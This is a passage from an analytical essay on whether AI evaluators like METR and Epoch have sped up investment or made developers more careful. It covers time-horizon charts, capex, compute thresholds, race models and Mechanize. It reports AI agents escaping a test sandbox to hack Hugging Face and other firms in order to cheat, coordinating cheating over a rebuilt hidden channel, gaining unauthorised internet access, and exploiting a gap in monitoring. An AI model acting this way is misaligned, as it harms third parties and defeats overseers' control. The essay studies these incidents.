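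The estimates are least certain at the top of the chart, where investors are most interested. By January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Cotra, who now works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In May 2026, METR warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

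Outsiders have also checked METR's statistics. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. It found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

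In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human completion times would affect METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. So far, the estimated rate of improvement looks more reliable than any single horizon.

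METR updated the chart again in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new collection includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Models kept improving exponentially on some skills but did worse when tasks required judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

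### Investors who quote the chart

The clearest example is *2026*, an essay that Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published in January 2026. "If there's one exponential curve to bet on," they wrote, it is the performance of agents on long tasks. They cited METR's seven-month doubling time and extrapolated that agents would reliably do a day of expert work by 2028, a year of it by 2034 and a century of it by 2037.

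These dates don't quite follow from METR's trend. Going from one working day to a working year of about 250 days takes eight doublings, or four years and eight months at that rate. Grady and Huang allowed about six years. They also wrote that agents would work "reliably", while METR's headline figure is for tasks a model fails half the time. But the seven-month rate was slower than METR's estimate for recent models, so their forecast wasn't the most optimistic one available.

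Extending any such trend line to a century of work is very speculative. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that few exponential trends last. AI could face shortages of energy or chips, and methods that work for software may not work on less formal problems.

It is hard to tell whether the essay brought any new money into AI. Grady and Huang were writing mainly for founders and urged them to build agents. Sequoia had already invested in several of their examples, including Harvey and OpenEvidence, so they may have seen METR's chart as a good argument for those investments.

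Press coverage makes stronger claims. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), reprinted from an article by Kevin Roose of the New York Times, describes Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or ending. Roose thought it might be only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart was holding up the global stock market. He also wrote that companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips in hopes of keeping the line going up. That last claim gets the motive wrong, because companies buy chips to build models that customers will pay for. Better models raise the line whether or not anyone publishes the chart.

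The chart mattered in the debate about whether AI is a financial bubble. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that by the end of 2025 many people considered the chart the main defense against predictions of a crash. When METR added Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to it in February 2026, the newsletter described shockwaves among investors. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says the whole tech world seems to hang on the latest update. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says businesspeople, engineers and researchers constantly repost the chart.

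People can repeat a statistic without being persuaded by it, though. The journalist Derek Thompson and a co-author complained that the debate over an AI bubble kept recycling a few statistics, and that believers in very powerful AI always quoted METR's task lengths. Thompson (2026) later wrote in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* that a metric loses precision as it becomes a meme. Roose also wrote that some readers merely looked for confirmation. If people use the chart to support what they already think, it may change few investments.

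None of these accounts names an investment that anyone made, enlarged or canceled because of the chart. This is weak evidence against an effect, because investors rarely publish their reasons and usually have several. Roose says that chief executives have radically changed their strategies because AI might one day replace whole departments, but he doesn't name the executives or show that METR's work, rather than something else they had read, changed their minds.

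### A prediction that fulfills itself

The 2026 essay *Measuring is not enough anymore* offers a theory of how the chart could speed up AI without anyone training on the tasks behind it. Its author, who made one of METR's test tasks, thinks the chart now helps AI companies more than the public and is now less proud of having done this kind of work.

The theory depends on a comparison with Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue. According to the essay, the "law" became a target. Moore said in 2000 that it had turned into "a self-fulfilling prophecy", and Carver Mead, who coined the phrase "Moore's law", thought it was about "what you're allowed to believe". Chip companies believed they would lose business if they fell behind the predicted pace, so all of them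 invested enough to keep up.

An investor who trusts METR's trend line expects the length of tasks AI can complete to double again, and pays for the computers needed to achieve it. When a firm as famous as Sequoia does this, other investors follow, because venture capitalists copy one another. The doubling then happens on schedule, which makes the trend more convincing.

A commenter on the essay replied that METR published the chart in March 2025, so it can't have caused any of the progress up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already released. The commenter also argued that AI follows *scaling laws*, which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used in training. The commenter thought these laws were closer to laws of physics than to Moore's law because they don't depend on what anyone believes.

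The reply about dates is strong. It covers the recent acceleration as well as the long trend, because the original paper already noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. But the reply about scaling laws doesn't settle much, because scaling laws predict what a developer gets from a given amount of computing power, and somebody still has to pay for it. In another part of the talk that AI Engineer summarizes, Becker described a simple model in which horizons grow in proportion to the growth in computing power. If that growth slows by half, horizons take twice as long to double. In that model, the pace of progress depends heavily on money, so investors' beliefs can affect it too.

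A self-fulfilling prophecy could keep the line straight after March 2025, without making it steeper, when it would otherwise have flattened as companies ran short of money or confidence. If the trend stays steady after publication, the chart alone therefore can't show whether publication had a large effect or none.

METR's chart may also have less effect than Moore's law did. Moore ran a chip company and could act on his own prediction. Chip makers also depend on many suppliers to have new machines and materials ready at the same time, so a shared schedule helps all of them. AI developers need new chips, but they don't need METR's doubling time to know when to order them. The chart comes closest to being a shared target when developers compete over their scores. Roose reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried hard to beat each other on time horizons, and the essay's author believes this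 contributes noticeably to short-term progress. As with SWE-bench, though, customers would have rewarded better programming agents anyway.

### Epoch's data and paying clients

The most visible use of Epoch's training compute data in an argument for investment is probably in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He used Epoch's estimates to calculate how much more computing power was used to train GPT-4 than GPT-2, added gains from better algorithms, and extended the trend. He concluded that it was strikingly plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He then started an investment fund of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025.

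This comes closer to showing that trend data led to investment than anything known about METR's chart. According to Epoch AI, Aschenbrenner also gave it $200,000 in January 2025 to pilot a new benchmark. But he had worked at OpenAI and had his own reasons to expect fast progress. Without Epoch's data, he could have made rougher estimates from published papers and reached much the same conclusion. The data may have mattered more to his readers, who could check his argument against an independent source.

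*AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, draws more on METR's work. It combines METR-style task lengths with forecasts of computing power, a subject Epoch tracks. The AI Futures Project has called METR's chart the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. The forecasters meant the scenario as a warning about losing control of AI, but an investor could take it as a reason to buy shares in chip makers.

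Epoch also sells its expertise. It lists the following work for companies and public bodies, and may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000.

| Client or partner | Work | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Research on trends in scaling up reinforcement learning | 2025 |
| Bridgewater Associates (AIA Labs) | Consultations | 2025–26 |
| Google DeepMind | A joint report, model evaluations, and a test of its AI co-mathematician | 2024–26 |
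| OpenAI | FrontierMath, an audit of its data, and a checker for unsolved problems | 2024–26 |
| xAI | Model evaluations | 2025 |
| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark | 2024 |
| Blitzy | Software engineering evaluations | 2025 |
| Electric Power Research Institute | A joint report on energy demand from AI training | 2024–25 |
| British science and technology department | Consultations | 2024–25 |
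| EU AI Office | Technical consultations | 2026 |

Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidize its clients, and spends any profit on its mission, mainly public research. It prefers work it can publish and clients whose decisions affect the future of AI, especially governments. By that standard, an investment firm is a good client if Epoch's findings can change what it does.

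Published trends could increase or reduce investment in AI. Sequoia's equities arm presumably paid for research on reinforcement learning because it didn't know how long the gains would last. Such research could lead investors to wait if it predicts a slowdown. For example, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast growth in time horizons to developers spending more on reinforcement learning, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of their computing budget.

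Much of the money also never reaches a developer. When a hedge fund such as Bridgewater buys Nvidia or Alphabet shares on the stock market, it usually pays another shareholder. Higher share prices make it cheaper for a company to raise money later, and they encourage investors in private companies such as OpenAI. But this effect is less direct than when a venture capitalist buys shares directly from a new company.

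Epoch invests some of its own funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It explains that any gains would give it more money in the situations where its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge, but it also means Epoch benefits a little when investors become more optimistic about AI. Epoch doesn't say how large its holdings are.

### Spending before and after March 2025

If METR's chart had a large effect on investment, spending should have risen faster than companies had planned before it appeared. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta provide a test because they publish forecasts of their capital spending, and most of the recent growth in that spending is for AI. Together they spent about $175 billion in 2024. In January and February 2025, before the chart appeared, they told shareholders to expect roughly $240 billion for the year. By the end of October, their forecasts for 2025 totaled almost $290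 billion.

They had therefore planned more than half of the increase over 2024 before the chart came out. Other large commitments also came before the chart, including the plan OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years.

Growing customer demand is a simpler explanation for the later increase of about $50 billion, though METR may have contributed. Anthropic said in its September 2025 funding announcement that its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had grown from about $1 billion at the start of the year to more than $5 billion in August. It had also grown roughly tenfold in 2024, before METR's chart existed. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024 to $10 billion by June 2025. With customers spending that much more on AI, executives would have little need for an evaluator's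 chart to justify building another data center.

March 2025 may be the wrong date for this comparison, because investors started to treat the chart as evidence against a bubble only toward the end of that year. The sharpest test would compare investments just before and after the February 2026 update, which surprised people. But Anthropic and OpenAI had released the two new models earlier that month, so investors who seemed to react to the update may have been reacting to the models.

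Even without knowing how much money the chart attracted, it is possible to work out how much would matter. Suppose it makes the computing power available to developers larger by a share *s* at every date, and that computing power otherwise grows by a factor *g* each year. Developers then reach any given level earlier by

365 × ln(1 + *s*) / ln(*g*) days.

Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. If it grows fourfold a year (*g* = 4), an extra 1% of spending brings progress forward by 2.6 days, and an extra 10% by 25 days. For the three companies' October 2025 forecasts, an extra 1% means almost $3 billion of spending that would not otherwise have happened. By this measure, an essay that moves a few hundred million dollars into startups brings progress forward by less than a day.

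The answer is very different if the chart prevented a crash. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to one working month, or about 160 hours, takes about 3.3 doublings. That is a little over 13 months if horizons double every four months, and a little over 26 if a loss of confidence halves the growth of computing power and so stretches the doubling time to eight months. If METR's chart prevented that loss of confidence, it sped up progress to a one-month horizon by roughly a year. The newsletter implies such an effect when it describes the chart as a defense against talk of a crash, but it documents only the talk, and revenue growth gave investors another reason not to panic.

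METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is a more direct test of whether trend data attracts investment, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Investors could take that as good news about the company, even though METR was studying a danger.

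According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described this as protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. The public version therefore gave investors the main conclusion but revealed little to rivals about methods. Within about two weeks, Newsroom America described Anthropic's stock market debut as a blockbuster. Anthropic had planned the share sale before METR published, so the order of events doesn't show that the assessment raised the price.

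### Findings that cooled expectations

METR's next widely quoted result after the chart was less encouraging about AI. In July 2025, METR published a randomized trial of whether AI tools made programmers faster. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the programming tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers couldn't explain the result.

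Briefly's *Are We in an AI Bubble?*, a summary of an Atlantic article, reports that experts had predicted AI would make the developers almost 40% more productive. Afterward, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it than without it.

The trial was small, and its developers were unusually hard to help because they knew their projects so well. It doesn't contradict the time horizon, which METR measures on self-contained tasks against people who are new to the code. But it was a much better experiment than most people had seen, and skeptics used it to argue that AI programming was mostly hype. The Atlantic's *Just How Bad Would an AI Bubble Be?* (September 2025) opens by claiming that the promise of distant productivity gains was propping up the entire American economy, and it relied on METR's trial for evidence. A later Atlantic article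 by the same writer, Rogé Karma, came closer to the opposite view. *Measuring is not enough anymore* cites this later article as a case of METR's time horizon serving as evidence against a bubble.

METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that AI now probably made developers about 20% faster. This estimate is uncertain and may be too low, because by then many developers didn't want to take part if they had to do half of their tasks without AI, and some held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR advised caution about the size of that effect. People can misjudge how much AI helps them, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether it had made them faster or slower.

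The original trial doesn't seem to have reduced investment. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all raised their spending forecasts between the trial's publication in July 2025 and the end of October. It could still have had a smaller effect, for example if a cautious fund stayed out of AI after reading about it in the Atlantic. But anyone who takes press coverage as evidence that METR's chart contributed to the boom should also take it as evidence that the trial restrained investment.

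Newer data gives investors another reason for caution. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the models handled real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after Naam adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extending METR's trend with Epoch's general index of AI capabilities gives task lengths 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

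Some of that gap is expected. METR had estimated that an expert who knows a project might work up to ten times as fast as the people it timed, which would leave a gap of about three or four times. People also hand over harder work as models improve, so the companies' tasks aren't a fixed test. But Naam found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart implies, and differences in how people measure tasks can't easily explain slower growth. An investor who had taken Sequoia's dates seriously would have good reason to push them back.

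## Has capability information made developers and governments more careful?

Christiano expected information about dangerous capabilities to influence policy more than investment. By December 2026, the European Union, California and New York had passed laws on advanced AI, and AI companies had repeatedly paused training, restricted access or delayed models. If published results from METR, AISI or Epoch prompted these steps, the evaluators can claim the benefit they promised, but they can claim less if a company was reacting to its own tests or to a break-in by its own AI agents.

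### Compute thresholds in law

All three laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up training. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training compute would lead officials to expect.

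California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. California's strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish the capability thresholds they use, which they choose themselves, and describe how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model.

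For a standard language model, a common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It is just above the European line and far below the American one. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Epoch's 2024 estimate suggests, the largest training runs take about 20 months to get from one line to the other.

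Epoch's data may have helped lawmakers choose these numbers. Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the European threshold is just below the compute used for the strongest model available when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. But other analysts had made similar estimates, so the negotiators may not have relied on Epoch's. The American figure is the same as one in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023.

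Epoch AI could more plausibly help officials apply the thresholds. Many developers keep their training compute secret, and Epoch had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold by mid-2025. It lists consultations for the EU AI Office in 2026 but doesn't say what they were about. Epoch makes no policy recommendations, though it says it might estimate how many developers a compute rule would affect and point out that keeping the number small would require a higher threshold. Such advice could lead lawmakers to cover fewer developers as easily as more.

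Compute is also only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. The additions that Davidson and colleagues studied can make a model much more capable while adding almost nothing to the compute that regulators count. The AI Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission use benchmark results to apply its stricter rules to a model below the compute threshold. In those decisions, evaluators' scores could matter more than Epoch's compute estimates.

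### OpenAI's test of Astra

AI companies have also set capability thresholds for themselves. In 2023, METR promoted policies in which a company commits in advance to particular precautions if its models reach particular levels of ability. Anthropic and OpenAI both published such policies before the end of that year. Evaluators may have encouraged more caution by promoting these policies than by publishing any score, but the policies only help if companies act on them.

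OpenAI faced that test in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments of Astra, then unreleased, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in cyberattacks. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help.
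- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced the finding the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers, so it built a private version from 20 serious, more recently publicized flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In an expert-led assessment, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. On September 1, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model.

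This is the clearest case of a developer holding back because of test results before the model had harmed anyone. A public benchmark contributed, but the most important evidence came from OpenAI's own tests and from experts. The restraint was also limited, since the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy called for a halt to development at this level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI paused only the work that fell short. In the same announcement that called Astra Critical, OpenAI said the safeguards were now good enough for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

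### The pauses after the breaches

OpenAI had another reason to be careful that August. In July, its agents had broken out of a test environment during a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for information to help them cheat on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased research model involved and restricted access to it (OpenAI, 2026).

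OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the breach and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28. It also extended its monitoring, which continues after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored.

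The breach probably mattered more than any evaluation score. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a timeline in which OpenAI had a warning weeks before the attack. Models in training had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they used shared systems to coordinate cheating. OpenAI noticed after this caused an outage, patched the flaws and resumed training. Within days, the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

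In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This accident led OpenAI to pause training of its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The test helped OpenAI decide when to resume training, which it did on October 1 after fixing the flaws.

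KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also held back a whole model, halting the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after its researchers raised safety concerns. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited this as an example of taking more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now also requires *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next stage.

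The table includes the steps Anthropic announced in November.

| Act of restraint in 2026 | Trigger the company or press reports gave |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Hugging Face breach and preliminary Astra results |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls short of new controls (August) | Its own evaluations and expert assessments |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days (September) | A model's unauthorized internet access |
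| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Its own researchers' safety concerns |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models (announced November) | Its own finding that its filters against misuse were too weak |
| Anthropic delays training its next model by six weeks (announced November) | A decision to raise its standards |

None of these triggers was a published score from METR, AISI or Epoch. The outside evaluators did more through private access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production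 safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Several of the accidents also happened during dangerous-capability tests. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its cyber abilities, and that Claude hacked three organizations. Anthropic found Claude's breaches by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Meta's Muse hacked another company because of a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, an outside security firm. These breaches made people more careful, but evaluators can't fairly count that caution as a benefit of their work, because careless testing helped cause the harm.

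OpenAI's two training pauses with known dates total 25 days. The field lost less time than that, because OpenAI continued some of its work and its competitors kept training.

### Anthropic drops a pledge and then delays a model

Anthropic's original policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. The company removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic weakened its commitment when it had far more evidence about dangerous capabilities than in 2023.

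Later that year Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Evidence about the speed of progress can therefore persuade someone who runs an AI company. Outside evaluators probably weren't his main source, since he could see Anthropic's internal results and METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace came a month after the essay.

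On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January and was assigning more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. Johnson's (2026) *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* quotes him saying that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

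So a company can still pause after dropping a promise to do so. But outsiders can't rely on a voluntary delay as they could on a kept promise. Amodei announced this delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, while the company was under pressure to meet investors' expectations. Anthropic could end the delay whenever it judged its own progress sufficient.

### When knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

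Under Anthropic's revised policy, whether the company pauses depends partly on how far ahead it is. Published capability results help a company judge its lead, and could make the company more or less cautious.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a simple model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman proposed in 2016. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful technology. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins, and its safety level, between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding disaster.

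Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader's best choice of safety is then

*s* = *Δ* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1,

where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. The quantity *e* is how bad it is for a team if a rival wins safely, from 0 (as good as winning itself) to 1 (as bad as disaster). If the leader chose more safety than this, the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. Take *e* = 0.5. A leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. News of a large lead allows caution, while news of a close race is dangerous.

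Emery-Xu, Park and Trager thought the model was unrealistic in assuming that the more capable team always wins and that only the winner's behavior affects safety. They noted that AI companies regularly publish their capabilities and still invest in safety, which the older model doesn't predict. They added a *decisiveness* parameter, which sets how strongly capability determines the winner. When it is zero, every team has an equal chance of winning, whatever it does.

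One simple way to write this for two competitors with performance *x*₁ and *x*₂ is to give the first a chance of winning of

*x*₁ᵈ / (*x*₁ᵈ + *x*₂ᵈ),

where *d* is decisiveness. Suppose the two are level, and one could improve its performance by 10% by accepting a 10% risk of disaster. At *d* = 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.4%, but its chance of winning without a disaster falls to 47%. Cutting corners isn't worth it. At *d* = 10, the chance of winning safely rises to 65%, so it is tempting. If both competitors give in, they are level again and both have accepted the danger.

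Emery-Xu and colleagues compared three states of knowledge: nobody knows anyone's capability, each competitor knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. When decisiveness is low, the race is safe in all three. As decisiveness rises, the second state is at first the most dangerous, because some competitors wrongly believe they are behind and start to race. Public knowledge becomes the most dangerous only when the race is highly decisive, so disclosure can do harm in those races but helps in uncertain ones.

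They also let the loser's behavior affect safety. This makes weaker competitors more careful, because their choices matter even if they lose. But each competitor bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, and this second effect is stronger, so the overall risk rises. They warned against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

It is hard to tell how much finishing first in the AI race matters. Mathur reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If a company can finish a few months late and still do well, publishing information about capabilities probably makes the race safer. But results that show a near tie could encourage recklessness if the first company to automate AI research could pull permanently ahead.

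Accurate information can also make a company less careful if it shows that the company is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Participants in a simplified game have much less at stake than a company, but the result is a reason to doubt that correcting false beliefs is enough to make developers careful. Public information is also out of date. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes in its race model that rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay. A ranking of released models may show a wide gap when the unreleased ones are about equally capable, or the reverse.

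### Whether evaluations reassure without restraining

Soares feared in 2023 that evaluations would give people a false sense of security. A company that tests its models for danger looks responsible, and officials may see less need for rules that would force it to stop. If so, evaluations could make the world less careful.

Some events of 2026 fit this worry. OpenAI decided by itself that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its policy just as a model approached the highest level. The company said it wanted a broader approach, but a threshold is a weak constraint if the company can change it when a model reaches it. The blogger thezvi considers even Anthropic's standard of caution "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.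 If he is right, other companies would not become safe by copying Anthropic, the most careful company in the industry.

People can also take too much reassurance from a good test. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. The trial is better evidence of what people could do with those models, but it is weak evidence of what they could do with models released a year later. Anyone who treats the result as a general finding about AI will be too relaxed. CSIS recommends that evaluators disclose such limits instead of presenting a score as a complete measure of risk.

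The best evidence against the objection is OpenAI's pause of some Astra work in August. The company acted within a day of reaching its conclusion, even though the pause set back its own research. Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had disclosed that attack less than three weeks earlier and might have reacted more mildly to the same scores without it. A less dramatic example from June 2025 is easier to interpret because it came a year before the breaches. As its models approached the "High" threshold in biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more testing with outside experts. Tests alone seem to have been enough to make the company add precautions, though it is less clear that they would have made it stop work.

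Evaluations do sometimes lead to restraint, so the objection is too strong if it means that they never do. It is more convincing as a reason to doubt that publishing results will be enough, because the companies still decided how to respond. They have since given evaluators more access. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators could catch problems that a published benchmark would miss, but access alone doesn't let them stop a training run.

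Amodei's proposed legislation, as Mathur describes it, would have government agencies or licensed outside organizations test frontier models, and would let regulators block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. The European Commission can already restrict or recall a model under the AI Act. California's law gives officials no comparable power. A developer there that finds a dangerous ability must follow its published policy and report serious incidents, but it decides for itself whether to continue.

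## How far has Mechanize sped up AI development?

Staff who learn to test AI systems at an evaluator can use the same skills to train them elsewhere. Mechanize is the best-known case. On April 17, 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced that their new company would make simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data for "the full automation of the economy". All three had worked at Epoch AI, which Besiroglu had helped to start.

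### The founders leave Epoch

Matthew Barnett had already left Epoch when Mechanize launched. Dyos reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (2025) that Besiroglu and Ege Erdil planned to stay "for another month or so", which puts their departures around late May. A fourth employee left Epoch to help start Mechanize.

Mechanize's first backers included Nat Friedman, a former head of the code-hosting company GitHub; Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic. *AI Startup Mechanize Aims To Replace All Professional Roles*, which summarizes a New York Times interview with Besiroglu, also names Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist.

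Much of the public reaction was hostile. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic took the launch as "approximate confirmation" that Epoch's research was feeding directly into work on the most capable AI. The announcement didn't establish that. The founders clearly thought their experience would help them make training tasks, but nothing suggests they took Epoch's private tests with them.

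### What Mechanize sells

Mechanize started with software engineering because a computer can check whether code works. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* describes Mechanize's product as a prompt, a working codebase and a grader. One engineer takes each task from idea to finished grader in about a week, and spends most of that time making the grader fair, consistent and hard to cheat.

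Mechanize published one large example, GBA Eval, in May 2026. It gives an agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator, a program that lets a modern computer run games made for the old handheld console. *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that Mechanize considers existing public tests a poor guide to whether AI can complete whole software projects.

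Mechanize released that test as a benchmark, but a developer could train on a task like it. Suppose the grader runs 200 small programs on the agent's emulator, compares the results with those from a real console, and gives a reward of 1 if they all match and 0 if they don't. The developer buys the task, installs it on its own computers and has its model attempt it 64 times. A common training method then gives each attempt a score of

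*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *σ*,

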